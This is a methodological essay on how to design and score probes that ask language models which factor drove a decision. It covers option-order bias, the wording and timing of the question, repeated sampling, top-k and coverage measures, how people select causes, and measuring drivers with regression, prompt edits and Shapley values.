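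For most uses, it seems better to allow neutral answers by default and to use a forced version on a subset to see which factor the model picks when it would otherwise answer "tied".

### The order of the options

The direction of order effects differs between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT, the Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale of survey questions shifted a small Phi-3 model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, toward the options listed later. These models are old or small, so current ones may lean differently or not at all.

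Larger comparisons suggest that the effect of option order is often modest on average. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each and rotated the options through all ten positions. By a standard measure of association, position had a negligible effect. Yet in one cultural group of answers, the option in first place received 15.6% of the choices, where an even split would be 10%. A bias of that size may matter little in an average over thousands of dilemmas, but it can change the answer when a model is asked once to name a single factor.

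*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the most useful account of what makes up order effects. Park and Lee tested 41 versions of open-weight models (models whose makers publish the parameters) on multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order, and their positional skew describes how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the positions.

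Only questions that flip can make the overall distribution uneven. If a model always names safety, then over four rotations its answer lands once in each position. Ok and colleagues use this to show that, for a balanced set of orders,

$$\text{SD of all position shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew},$$

where the skew is the standard deviation of the position shares among the flipping questions alone.

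Suppose a probe covers 100 decisions with four attributes each, and the stated factor flips in 30 of them. If 40% of the answers for those 30 decisions name the first attribute in the list, and the answers for the other 70 are spread evenly over the four positions, the first position gets 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 40% = 29.5% of all answers. If only 10 decisions flip in a second probe, but 70% of their answers name the first attribute, the first position again gets 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 70% = 29.5%. Someone who checks only how often the model picks the first attribute would judge the two probes equally reliable, although the first has three times as many unstable answers.

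Flips were most common when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Weaker models flip more, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, which held even among questions the model got wrong in every order. An attribution probe would presumably be least stable when two factors contributed almost equally to the decision. No one has confirmed this for probes, and a model that doesn't know what drove its decision could be uncertain even when one factor contributed much more than the other.

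Part of the problem comes from option letters. In their review, Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which removing the letters A to D reduced the unevenness in GPT-3.5's accuracy across answer positions from 5.5 to 1.0 points on one benchmark. A probe can avoid letters by asking for the factor's name, as Freedman and Toni do. Didenko and colleagues also report that telling the model the order is random doesn't remove the bias.

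The remaining option is to rotate the order of the attributes. In Freedman and Toni's benchmark, the attributes in the drug profiles appear in four fixed orders, which put every attribute in every position once, and each drug appears equally often as A and as B. But each problem uses only two of the four orders, so attribute positions are balanced across the whole benchmark but not within a single problem.

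Averaging over option orders makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines each order with its reverse. It removed about a third of the flips, partly by giving the same wrong answer each time. An attribution that stays the same in every rotation of the options may therefore still be false.

### "Could have influenced" or "did change"

Changing the verb in a probe can change the question. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published study, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty estimation problems with a misleading number planted in the prompt. One prompt included the claim that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the true figure. When told to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" the estimate, the models listed the planted number in about 100% of replies. When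 told to list only what had actually changed the estimate, compared with the answer they would have given otherwise, they listed it in between 5% and 9% of replies.

The planted number had a measurable effect in only 8 of the 60 combinations of problem and model. The "could" answers are still correct for the question asked, since a misleading number could bias an estimate, though they might look like widespread false attribution when judged by measured effects. They also show the habit of endorsing everything, which forced choice prevents.

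The "did" answers seem more informative. The models cited the planted number in 10 of the 24 replies in which the estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, and in 15 of the 336 in which it hadn't. But most of the 25 replies that cited the number came with estimates that had not moved that far. Some of the 24 shifts may also have been due to chance, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness.

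The result is preliminary for several reasons. In seven of the eight effective cases, the model's typical answer repeated the planted number, so the model may have treated the number as information from a source rather than being subtly swayed by it. The reviewers were AI agents. Most seriously, the scoring rule changed along with the wording. When the study rescored a sample of the "did" replies by the original, looser rule, between 42% and 79% of them counted as mentioning the number. The wording alone therefore accounts for a drop of perhaps 20 to 60 percentage points, and under the looser rule the models no longer singled out the cases where the number had mattered. What counts as naming a factor has to be fixed before the probe is run, which is another reason to use a closed list.

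Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, provide a stronger test of wording, although for a slightly different question. They gave models that read both text and images either a film's plot summary or its poster. Each model named the film's genres, then stated which genres it would name if it also had the missing item. The researchers then supplied that item and checked the model's prediction. For two of the ten models, they repeated the self-report with five wordings and compared each with the same measured behaviour.

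The original prompt told the models that repeating their current answer was the expected response if the missing item would add nothing. With that sentence, the models predicted a change in 10.3% of cases (the median across models and conditions). Without it, the figure rose to 32.0%. Two other wordings gave 17.6% and 20.9%, while swapping the order of two answer options barely changed the figure (9.7%). The answers actually changed in 68.8% of cases.

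One sentence roughly tripled the rate at which models predicted an effect, but the predicted rate stayed below half the true rate under every wording. If wording had been the only source of error, one of the five wordings might have closed the gap. None did, at least at the median, which suggests that the models also lacked information about how they would respond. The comparison covers only predictions about missing inputs, and reporting on past decisions may be easier.

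A probe should therefore avoid hinting at which answer is normal. Javadov and colleagues also avoided yes-or-no questions, because earlier work found that models' answers to agree/disagree items can shift sharply under paraphrases that keep the meaning. Instead, they had the model choose between two full statements, for example that the available evidence was sufficient or that it was insufficient. An attribution probe should be worded to cover what actually influenced the decision, and it should identify that decision. "Which factor did most to make you choose A over B?" does both, unlike "Which factor is most important?"

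### When to ask, and in which context

*The Self-Report Inversion* set out to show that it matters whether the model names its factor before or after it answers, but found almost no difference. The rates for the two orders were 100% and 99% under the "could" wording, and 8.9% and 5.0% under the "did" wording. The "did" rates come from too few replies to rule out a moderate effect.

It matters more whether the prompt already contains the probe when the model decides. In the same study, the planted number moved the estimate noticeably in 13.3% of cases when the prompt asked only for the estimate. This fell to 8.3% when the prompt asked for influences first and to 6.7% when it asked for them after the estimate. Even a request for reasons at the end of a prompt is part of the input when the model writes its answer. These numbers are small, but they agree with the drop in ChatGPT's accuracy that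 Huang and colleagues saw when they asked for explanations.

Javadov and colleagues measured this more directly by running every input with and without the request for a self-report. When the models had only a film's summary or only its poster, the request changed the answer in a median of 59.8% of cases. The test was strict because adding a single genre counted as a change. Some of the variation would also probably occur with any change of prompt. The models' accuracy fell by at most 8.9 points on this task, so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the changes. On driving questions with all the camera views available, the request changed about 12% of answers, typically with no loss of accuracy.

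The remedy is to let the model decide first, with no mention of a probe, and ask about the decision in a later turn. The probe then concerns the decision the model would have made anyway. The later turn should include the original prompt and the model's reply word for word. A language model's only record of an earlier exchange is the text in its context and stored calculations based on that text, so an exact copy loses little, except that some services drop a reasoning model's hidden thinking between turns.

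Asking in a fresh context also provides an outsider's guess. The experimenter describes the same case and the option chosen, without revealing that the model made the choice, and asks which factor probably drove it. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the model's first-person answers have to be more accurate than this guess.

### How many times to ask

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one reply is a weak basis for any claim about a particular decision. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in sampling) to zero doesn't fully solve this. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which a large model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. Even if a setting made the model return the same answer each time, the repeated answer wouldn't show how close the model was to giving a different one.

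Repeated samples are more useful when something varies between them. In one comparison that Didenko and colleagues describe, researchers used GPT-4 to judge other models' answers and compared two methods that cost the same. Six repeated samples agreed with human judges 60.9% of the time, while three repeated samples combined with three balanced orders agreed 62.5% of the time. The gain is small and comes from a judging task, not an attribution task.

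Didenko and colleagues also report a statistical model in which increasing the number of samples from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, because repeating a prompt can't average out an error that the prompt causes.

Some of the budget should go to varying the wording, for the same reason. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small design choices, such as the phrasing of a prompt or the choice of model, could shift the labels that models gave to business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend budgeting separately for the number of wordings, samples per wording and models. In an attribution probe, switching models would also change the model that made the decision, so only the wordings and samples can be varied.

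Repeated answers about one decision are not independent evidence. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, $1+\rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of answers per decision and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same decision. With 100 decisions, 8 answers each and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 6.6, so the 800 answers provide about as much information about the probe's overall accuracy as 121 independent ones. Adding decisions therefore usually improves precision more than adding repeats.

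### A template and a rotation scheme

For the drug task, a follow-up question along these lines would reflect most of the evidence above:

> You chose drug A over drug B. Which factor contributed most to that choice? Answer with exactly one of these words: efficacy, safety, adherence, durability, tied, other, unknown. "Tied" means two or more factors contributed about equally. "Other" means something not listed, including the order or wording of the material, contributed most. "Unknown" means you cannot tell.

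The question names the decision and the alternative, asks what actually influenced the choice, and doesn't indicate which answer is expected. It asks for a word rather than a letter. Before seeing any answers, the experimenter should decide how small the margin must be for "tied" to count as correct. A version for training or auditing could also state the counterfactual test that the answer has to pass.

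Each case needs two decisions, one with the first drug labelled A and one with the labels swapped. The experimenter saves both and then asks the probe four times about each, starting every time from the same saved exchange so that no answer can influence the next. The four versions use these orders:

| Order of the attributes | "Tied", "other", "unknown" with original labels | The same words with swapped labels |
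|---|---|---|
| efficacy, safety, adherence, durability | after the attributes | before |
| safety, durability, efficacy, adherence | before the attributes | after |
| durability, adherence, safety, efficacy | after the attributes | before |
| adherence, efficacy, durability, safety | before the attributes | after |

Every attribute appears once in each position and directly follows every other attribute exactly once. Simple rotation meets only the first condition, because it keeps most neighbouring attributes together. The order of attributes in the drug profiles should also vary between cases, but not within a case, because changing it there could change the decision.

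This takes ten short calls per case, two for the decisions and eight for the probes. If the four answers about a saved decision agree, the factor they name is the stated factor. If they don't, the experimenter should record the decision as unstable and keep all four answers, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement. A team that can't make ten calls for every case can run the full scheme on a sample, use a single randomly chosen order for the rest, and publish the sample's flip rate next to the results.

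## What one name or a short list leaves out

Suppose a model can identify how much each factor contributed to its decision, understands the question and answers honestly. Anything missing from its answer is then missing only because the format limits it to one name or a short list.

In the drug example, the perfect reporter gives "efficacy" as its top-1 answer, although efficacy supplied only 55% of the support for A (1.2 of 2.2) and safety supplied the rest. The answer also omits the two attributes that counted against A, durability (−0.6) and adherence (−0.8).

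The opposing factors matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the choice. If the drugs had been equal on durability and adherence, the contributions would have summed to +2.2, and the model would have picked A 90% of the time instead of 69%. The perfect reporter gives the same top-1 and top-2 answers in both cases. If asked which factor counted most against A, it would need one more word to name adherence.

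The margin, which is 0.2 here, shows how close the runner-up came. A second measure, coverage, is the share of the total support that the named factors hold:

$$\text{coverage at } k = \frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest contributions to the chosen option}}{\text{sum of all contributions to the chosen option}}$$

Only factors that favoured the chosen option count. In the drug example, coverage is 55% for one factor and 100% for two.

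A factor can lead by a wide margin and still cover less than half of the support. If one factor holds 40% and six others hold 10% each, the leader is well ahead, but naming it alone leaves out 60% of the support. If two factors hold 51% and 49%, naming both covers everything, but a slightly different measurement could reverse their order. When the margin is that small, a mismatch between the stated factor and the measured driver is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know what drove its decision. When coverage is low, even a clearly correct top-1 answer is a poor summary of the decision.

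An answer can have full coverage and still be incomplete, because the measure ignores opposing factors. If the denominator includes contributions in both directions (3.6 in total), efficacy accounts for 33% and the top two factors together account for 61%. Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should state which denominator they used.

### Two causes acting together

Suppose a lender rejects anyone who has a low income *or* a past default, and an applicant has both. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough for a rejection. If the lender instead requires both for a rejection, removing either one gets the applicant approved. Each factor's influence is therefore 0 under the "or" rule and 1 under the "and" rule.

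The Shapley value, the method SHAP uses to divide credit among factors, doesn't distinguish between these rules. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the outcome, where 1 means a rejection, when the factors are introduced one at a time in every possible order.

| Order | "Or" rule: income adds | "Or" rule: default adds | "And" rule: income adds | "And" rule: default adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
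| Income first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Default first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

"Low income" is an equally good top-1 answer under both rules, but the applicant needs to know which rule the lender used. Raising her income would get her the loan under the "and" rule, but under the "or" rule she would still be rejected for the default. A top-2 answer doesn't help, because it lists the same two factors in both cases. A short phrase such as "either was enough" or "it took both" would show how the factors combine.

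Philosophers call the "or" case overdetermination. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give the example of a woman who gets a tan after visiting sunny Rome and a tanning salon. She would have tanned without the salon, so by the simplest test the salon was not a cause. Many philosophers repair the test by asking whether the salon would have mattered in some other circumstances, such as if she hadn't gone to Rome. By the repaired test, low income and the past default are both causes of the rejection.

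Other definitions of cause lead to different answers. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses one that allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. Taken literally, this definition makes the two factors together the cause of the rejection and neither a cause by itself, so a top-1 probe has no correct answer. An experimenter who tests influence by removing one factor at a time gets a similar result and would score naming either factor as a false attribution.

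A third kind of case produces the same rejections as the "or" rule but does have one right answer. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and her throw is plainly the cause, although Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. A lending program that checks income first and stops at the first failure works the same way. It rejects the applicant for low income without checking the default, so "low income" is fully correct. But if the experimenter removes the low income, the program checks the default and rejects the applicant anyway. Tests that only change the inputs can't distinguish this program from one that uses both facts. It is also unclear what stopping early would mean for a language model, which has the whole application in its context before it answers.

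Factors do seem to have joint effects on language models' decisions. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement by the defendant. A lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse. In Wu's regression, the coefficient for the combination of emotion and remorse was positive for 17 of the 20 models, meaning each did more to reduce the verdict's severity when the other was also strong. The coefficient was statistically significant for eight.

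Wu also concludes that emotion or remorse alone can backfire. The evidence for this is weaker, because the regression's separate coefficients each describe the effect of one factor when the other scores zero, and no statement scored below 1. But the joint effect is enough to cause a problem for a probe that asks the juror which factor mattered more. If remorse softens a verdict mainly when the statement is also moving, that question has no clear answer.

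### Counting answers over many decisions

People often use probes to describe a model's habits, by asking about many decisions and counting the answers. Even perfect answers can then add up to a false picture. Suppose the support in 100 decisions divides as follows:

| | Efficacy | Safety | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of support in 50 decisions | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Share of support in the other 50 | 15% | 40% | 45% |
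| Average share | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Times named by a top-1 probe | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Times named by a top-2 probe | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Safety has the highest average share, but the model never names it in response to the top-1 probe. An analyst who saw only the counts would conclude that the model ignores safety. Elections that count only first choices have the same weakness, since a candidate who is everyone's close second gets no votes.

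The top-2 counts rank safety first partly by luck. Suppose instead that safety has 10% of the support in each of the 100 decisions, while efficacy has the other 90% in half of them and durability has it in the rest. Safety again appears in the top two 100 times and the others 50 times each, although safety's average share is 10% and theirs are 45% each. Whatever the value of k, the counts don't include the size of each factor's share.

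A factor left out of a perfectly accurate top-k list can hold at most $1/(k+1)$ of the support, because each of the k listed factors has at least as large a share. That limit is a half for one name, a third for two and a fifth for four. A factor that never appears in thousands of top-1 answers may still have supplied almost half of the support every time.

This matters most when an auditor is looking for a small, constant bias like the one in Amazon's recruiting software. Suppose a hiring model gives every woman a contribution of −0.2 for her gender, and another factor always counts more heavily against her. A woman who would otherwise have a 50% chance of an interview has a 45% chance, so a thousand such applicants get about 50 fewer interviews. A top-1 probe would miss this bias even if the model always named its largest factor correctly, because that factor is never gender.

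### Choosing how many factors to ask for

Any fixed k suits some decisions better than others. If a probe asks for two factors when only one decided the matter, the model has to add another that had little or no influence, and if it had none, the format has produced a false attribution. If many factors contributed, the same probe leaves some out. Asking for "at most" k factors removes the padding, but the list is still incomplete when more than k factors contributed.

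The alternative is a coverage threshold, which calls for the shortest list that reaches some share of the support, such as 80%.

| How the support divides | Coverage of a top-2 list | Names needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 4%, 3%, 3% | 94% | 1 |
| 55%, 45% (the drug example) | 100% | 2 |
| 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 55% | 4 |

With a threshold, the length of the list is informative, because a single name means that one factor dominated. But the model needs access to the factors' shares, not just their order, which takes more self-knowledge than naming the largest factor. The perfect reporter can do this, but a real model might write a list of the usual length whatever the shares are. Thresholds also make small differences matter too much. If the threshold is 80%, a factor with an 81% share is listed alone, while one with 79% must be listed with another.

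For most purposes, it makes sense to estimate each factor's contribution in a sample of decisions and see how coverage grows with k. If two factors reach 80% coverage in nearly all of them, a top-2 probe leaves out little. If coverage varies a lot between decisions, the list length should vary too, perhaps up to four reasons, the practical limit suggested in the commentary on Regulation B. Either way, readers can see how much a typical list leaves out if the sample's average coverage is published.

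All of these numbers depend on how the experimenter divides the input into factors. Splitting efficacy into two equal entries, as in the earlier example, makes safety the top-1 answer. The split matters less with a coverage threshold, because a list that must reach 80% includes safety and both halves of efficacy, so readers can still see that efficacy mattered.

Merging can mislead in the opposite direction. If the drug experiment combined safety (+1.0) and adherence (−0.8) into one factor called "tolerability", that factor would contribute only +0.2. Efficacy's share of the support would rise from 55% to 86%, and its margin from 0.2 to 1.0, making the top-1 answer look like a nearly complete explanation. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only between probes that use the same list, and it is safest not to merge factors that can pull in opposite directions.

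### The cause that people pick

The perfect reporter always names the largest contributor, but people asked for "the" cause of something often don't. Woodward describes causal selection as singling out one or a few causally relevant factors as the cause and treating the others as background. If lightning starts a fire in dry leaves, people name the lightning, although the fire also needed the dry leaves.

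Some selection among causes is unavoidable. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, cites a story about a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long but has a causal chain of over 20 events and 30 causes. According to the review, people tend to choose causes that are recent, abnormal or intended, and features that differ between what happened and the foil, the alternative it is compared with.

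Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, reports that most philosophers have followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that there is only a pragmatic answer to why people single out one cause of an event from many. David Lewis, whose theory covered all the causes of an event equally, wrote in 1973 that he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination". Franklin-Hall proposes a more principled answer based on a trade-off between abstraction and stability. Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that the choice depends on what the event is being compared with. Schweder holds the related view that the beliefs of the person asking and the person answering determine a reference class, which helps determine which factor explains the event.

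Psychological experiments have since found regular patterns in people's causal judgments, many of which involve norms. An influential 2009 paper by Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe connects these judgments to whether an event breaks a norm, either by being unusual or by violating a rule. In one story, a secretary can't write down an important message because a staff member and a faculty member have both taken pens from her desk. Only staff are allowed to take pens. Both acts were necessary for the problem to occur, but people agree more strongly that the faculty member caused it.

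One person's violation can also make another person seem less of a cause. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) proposed a model to explain such effects. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* calls this effect causal supersession, and its experiment with 1,008 participants supported two further predictions of the model. In the pen story, the staff member's contribution is the same whether or not faculty may take pens, so contributions alone can't explain these judgments.

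The model that Icard and colleagues propose also predicts the opposite preference when either cause is enough. Woodward explains their measure of causal strength as a weighted average:

$$\kappa(C) = P(\text{not } C)\times \text{necessity} + P(C)\times \text{sufficiency}$$

Here $P(C)$ is how common the factor is, necessity is the probability that the outcome would disappear without it, and sufficiency is the probability that adding it would produce the outcome. In the lender example, suppose 40% of applicants have a low income, 10% have a past default, and the two are unrelated. The applicant again has both.

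| | Low income | Past default | Cause people would tend to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength under the "and" rule | 0.64 | 0.94 | past default |
| Strength under the "or" rule | 0.40 | 0.10 | low income |

Under the "and" rule, necessity is 1 for both factors, and the rarer one scores higher. Under the "or" rule, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the score is how common the factor is. The Shapley value is one half for both factors under both rules. In two studies, Icard and colleagues found that people's judgments favor the normal cause in "or" cases.

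A language model that has learned from human explanations may answer in this way too. If it names the past default when income contributed slightly more, a scorer will record an error, even though the model used "the cause" as people ordinarily do. The usual top-1 format doesn't prevent this. Woodward reports that an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard found largely the same pattern when people had to choose which of two "because" statements better described what happened. But how common a factor is has no effect on people's answers when researchers ask how probable the factor would make the outcome if no other causes were present. Asking which factor "contributed most" is probably safer than asking for "the cause", but I can only guess how much safer it is for a language model.

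Some language models, like people, are more likely to call an event a cause when it is abnormal. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 144 stories from psychology papers and asked whether a given person or event caused the outcome. In one, a merry-go-round horse breaks under the weight of two children, one of whom was not allowed to get on. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" about an abnormal event than about a normal one. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 showed a stronger tendency than people did, while three small models showed none. Changing the prompting method also shifted the tendency considerably. All of these models are now old.

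Zhang and colleagues later tested nine models on 1,093 such stories, most of them rewritten by GPT-4o from a smaller set. Without special help, the models matched the majority human verdict in 55% to 65% of cases, and the two reasoning models did worst. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged about 66%, so the low scores partly reflect how often people disagree. Accuracy rose to 65% to 72% when a model first labelled features such as norm violations and then followed fixed rules based on psychological findings.

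Both studies asked about events in stories, not about the models' own decisions. They show that some models are sensitive to norms when they judge causes, so selection is a plausible source of error in attribution probes, but they don't establish that it occurs. An experimenter could check this fairly easily by telling a lending model either that past defaults are rare among its applicants or that they are common, and keeping the cases where the decision and the measured contributions are the same under both descriptions. If the model names the default more often when told that defaults are rare, selection is affecting its answers.

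### When a selective answer is what the listener needs

Omitting factors may not always make an explanation worse. Harding and colleagues argue that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve their goals. In their formal model, its value is how much hearing it increases the reward the listener can expect.

One of their examples shows how a true answer can be unhelpful. A house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor who knows both facts, asks why the house caught fire because he is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the roof alone explains the fire, the drought alone explains it, both were needed, or either was enough. The roof matters in three of the four, so he starts out 75% confident that thatched roofs cause fires.

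If someone tells Bob "because of the thatched roof", he rules out the possibility that only the drought mattered, and his confidence that the roof mattered rises to 100%. If they say "because of the drought", he rules out the roof-only possibility instead. The roof matters in two of the three possibilities that remain, so his confidence falls to 67%. If both causes were in fact necessary, both answers are true and neither cause contributed more than the other, but the drought answer makes Bob less confident that the roof mattered, even though it did.

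The same reasoning gives a purpose to people's preference for abnormal causes. Harding and colleagues suppose that a listener often wants to know which factor to change to get a different outcome across situations like the present one. Under the lender's "and" rule, changing whether an applicant has a default affects the decision for the 40% with low incomes, while changing income affects it only for the 10% with defaults. Under the "or" rule, changing income affects the decision for 90% of applicants and changing the default affects it for 60%. In both cases, people tend to name the factor that more often makes a difference. Woodward considers this a plausible rationale for selecting causes, though he notes that people's judgments don't always fit it.

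Harding and colleagues also account for how hard each message is to produce and to understand. A speaker should add another factor only if its benefit to the listener outweighs the extra effort. On this view, the best length for a list depends on who will read it. A rejected applicant may be better off with the one factor she can change this year than with three that she can't, even if one of those three contributed most.

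This reply is right about many everyday explanations, but it assumes that the speaker knows the true causes and cares only about helping the listener, as in the examples of Harding and colleagues. With an attribution probe, we can't assume that a language model knows what drove its decision. The model would also need to know what the listener wants, and the drug probe includes no information about who is asking.

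The defence is also too easy to use after the fact. If a model names something other than the measured driver, its developer can always say that it chose the more abnormal or more useful cause. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) raises the same worry about formal theories of causation that take normality into account, because a modeller can make any claim of the form "A caused B" false by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. The paper cites psychological research that limits the choice, but suggests that this research won't always yield a single correct ranking.

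The question therefore has to state the rule for selecting a factor. A lender could ask for the factor that the applicant could most easily change to get a different decision, and check the answer by making that change. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves over thousands of decisions should ask for the largest contributor and compare the answers with measured contributions rather than with what sounds most worth mentioning.

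## Measuring which factors drove the decision

To score an attribution probe, an experimenter needs evidence of what drove the decision other than the model's own account. The experimenter can get it by fitting a statistical model to many choices, or by editing the prompt for one decision and asking again. Shapley-style methods repeat the editing over many combinations of factors. All these approaches require very different numbers of queries, and they sometimes identify different factors as the driver of the same decision.

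### Fitting a model to many choices

The worked example started from known weights, but in practice the experimenter has to estimate them. Freedman and Toni did this separately for each theme (such as drugs) and each language model setting. They built 400 pairs of profiles, showed each pair in four versions that varied the order of the attributes and the A and B labels, and sampled three answers to every version. To these 4,800 choices they fitted a logistic regression:

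$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f\, d_{tf}$$

Here $t$ is a prompt, $f$ is an attribute, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model picks A given $t$. Low, medium and high are coded as −1, 0 and 1, and $d_{tf}$ is A's level on the attribute minus B's, so it ranges from −2 to 2. The regression estimates a weight $\beta_f$ for each attribute, and $\beta_0$ is the model's tendency to pick A when the drugs are equal on every attribute.

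The product $\beta_f d_{tf}$ is the attribute's contribution to the decision. The measured driver is the attribute that contributes most to the chosen option, as in the worked example.

Freedman and Toni checked the fit on 100 new pairs. The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices, against 69.2% for a rule that weights all four attributes equally. The remaining errors may come from randomness in the language model's answers rather than a bad fit. If a model picks A 69% of the time on some prompt, no method can correctly predict its answers to that prompt more than 69% of the time.

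These errors do affect scoring, however. In their main results, Freedman and Toni define the driver by the choice the regression predicted, not the choice the model made. Suppose the regression predicts A, but the model picks B and correctly names its strongest reason for B. The scorer marks this as a mismatch because the recorded driver is a reason for A. The regression mispredicts about 20% of choices, so even a model that always named its strongest reason correctly could score only about 80%. Some of their other analyses use the observed choice, which suits a probe better.

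The rule also selects the driver only from the attributes. If $\beta_0$ were 1.5 and no attribute contributed more than 1.2, the strongest push towards A would come from its label or its place in the prompt, but the rule would still select an attribute. Treating $\beta_0$ as one more factor is safer.

A fitted model is a reconstruction of how the language model decides, and different reconstructions can predict its choices equally well. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives to their original regression. One has separate weights for one-step and two-step differences, and the other mostly looks up how often the language model picked A for each exact combination of differences. All three predicted new choices with almost the same accuracy (80.4% to 80.6%). But the original regression and the lookup version gave different drivers in about 7% of cases across the three main themes, and in 11%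 of cases for drugs. Predictive accuracy can't show which is right in those cases.

Each weight is also an average over thousands of choices. If safety affects a model's choices mainly when efficacy is low, a single weight for safety overstates its role in some decisions and understates it in others. But pooling reduces the data needed, because the same choices can be used to analyze every decision about drugs. By a rough calculation with the weights in the drug example, 4,800 choices would estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.03, and the margin of 0.2 between efficacy and safety would be nearly three standard errors wide.

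### Changing one factor and asking again

Editing a factor in the prompt tests its effect on a particular decision without assuming that the effects of different factors are additive. The experimenter can remove the factor, neutralise it by giving every option the same value, or change its value. Freedman and Toni tested both removing and neutralising each attribute in 400 test prompts. To neutralise an attribute, they set it to "medium" for both options.

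In the drug example, neutralising efficacy lowers the chance of A from 69% to 40%, so a model that first picked A gives a different answer 60% of the time. It would do so 31% of the time even without the edit, so efficacy's influence is 29 points rather than 60. Neutralising safety lowers the chance of A to 45%, so safety's influence is 24 points. Anyone who reports how often an edit changed the answer should also report how often the answer changed without one.

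These percentages have to come from repeated answers. If the true chance of A is $p$ and the model answers $n$ times, the observed share of A answers has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances of two versions add when the experimenter compares them. With 800 answers per version, the standard error of the difference between 40% and 45% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{800}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{800}}\approx 0.025,$$

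so the gap of 5 points is about two standard errors. Even this is optimistic. An experiment of that size has only an even chance of observing a gap that large, since the estimate falls below the true value half the time. An 80% chance takes about 1,600 answers per version.

Showing that efficacy mattered at all takes far fewer answers. The fall from 69% to 40% reaches two standard errors with 22 answers per version. Experimenters can therefore check whether a named factor had a large influence, but they usually can't collect enough answers to check whether it narrowly beat the runner-up.

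*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that return only text from those that also return the probability of each output token. With the second kind, a single call can give the probability of "A" directly, instead of many calls to estimate it. This works less well if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability then depends on which reasoning it happened to write.

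Editing a prompt may also make it unnatural. If a drug profile has no safety rating, the model might treat the omission as a sign that the rating was bad. Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues point out in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning* that later sentences in longer texts often refer to earlier ones, so deleting one sentence can change what the others mean. A model may also use a fact in a shortened text that it didn't use in the full one. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, describes replacing words with plausible alternatives to keep the text natural. But changing "three missed payments" to "one missed payment" measures the effect of the difference between three and one, not the whole effect of missed payments.

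Editing one factor at a time also misses joint causes, as the lender's "or" rule showed, so the factors in a top-k answer should be tested together. Pirenne and colleagues use two scores suited to this. To measure necessity, they remove all the selected passages and check whether the answer's probability falls to its level with no context. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those passages and check whether the probability stays at its level with the full context. In the drug example, neutralising efficacy and safety together lowers the probability of A to 20%, while neutralising the other two attributes instead raises it to 90%.

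### Dividing credit between many factors

The lender example gave Shapley values for two factors. For factor $i$ among any number of factors, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ factors and $S$ is any group that doesn't include $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the outcome, such as the chance of A, when only the factors in $S$ are present. The bracket is what $i$ adds to that group, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

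In the drug example, the Shapley values are about +26 points for efficacy, +22 for safety, −13 for durability and −17 for adherence. Apart from rounding, they add up to 19 points, the gap between 50% with everything neutralised and 69% with the full profiles. The effects of neutralising one factor at a time (+29, +24, −11 and −14) add up to about 28 points, which is more than that gap.

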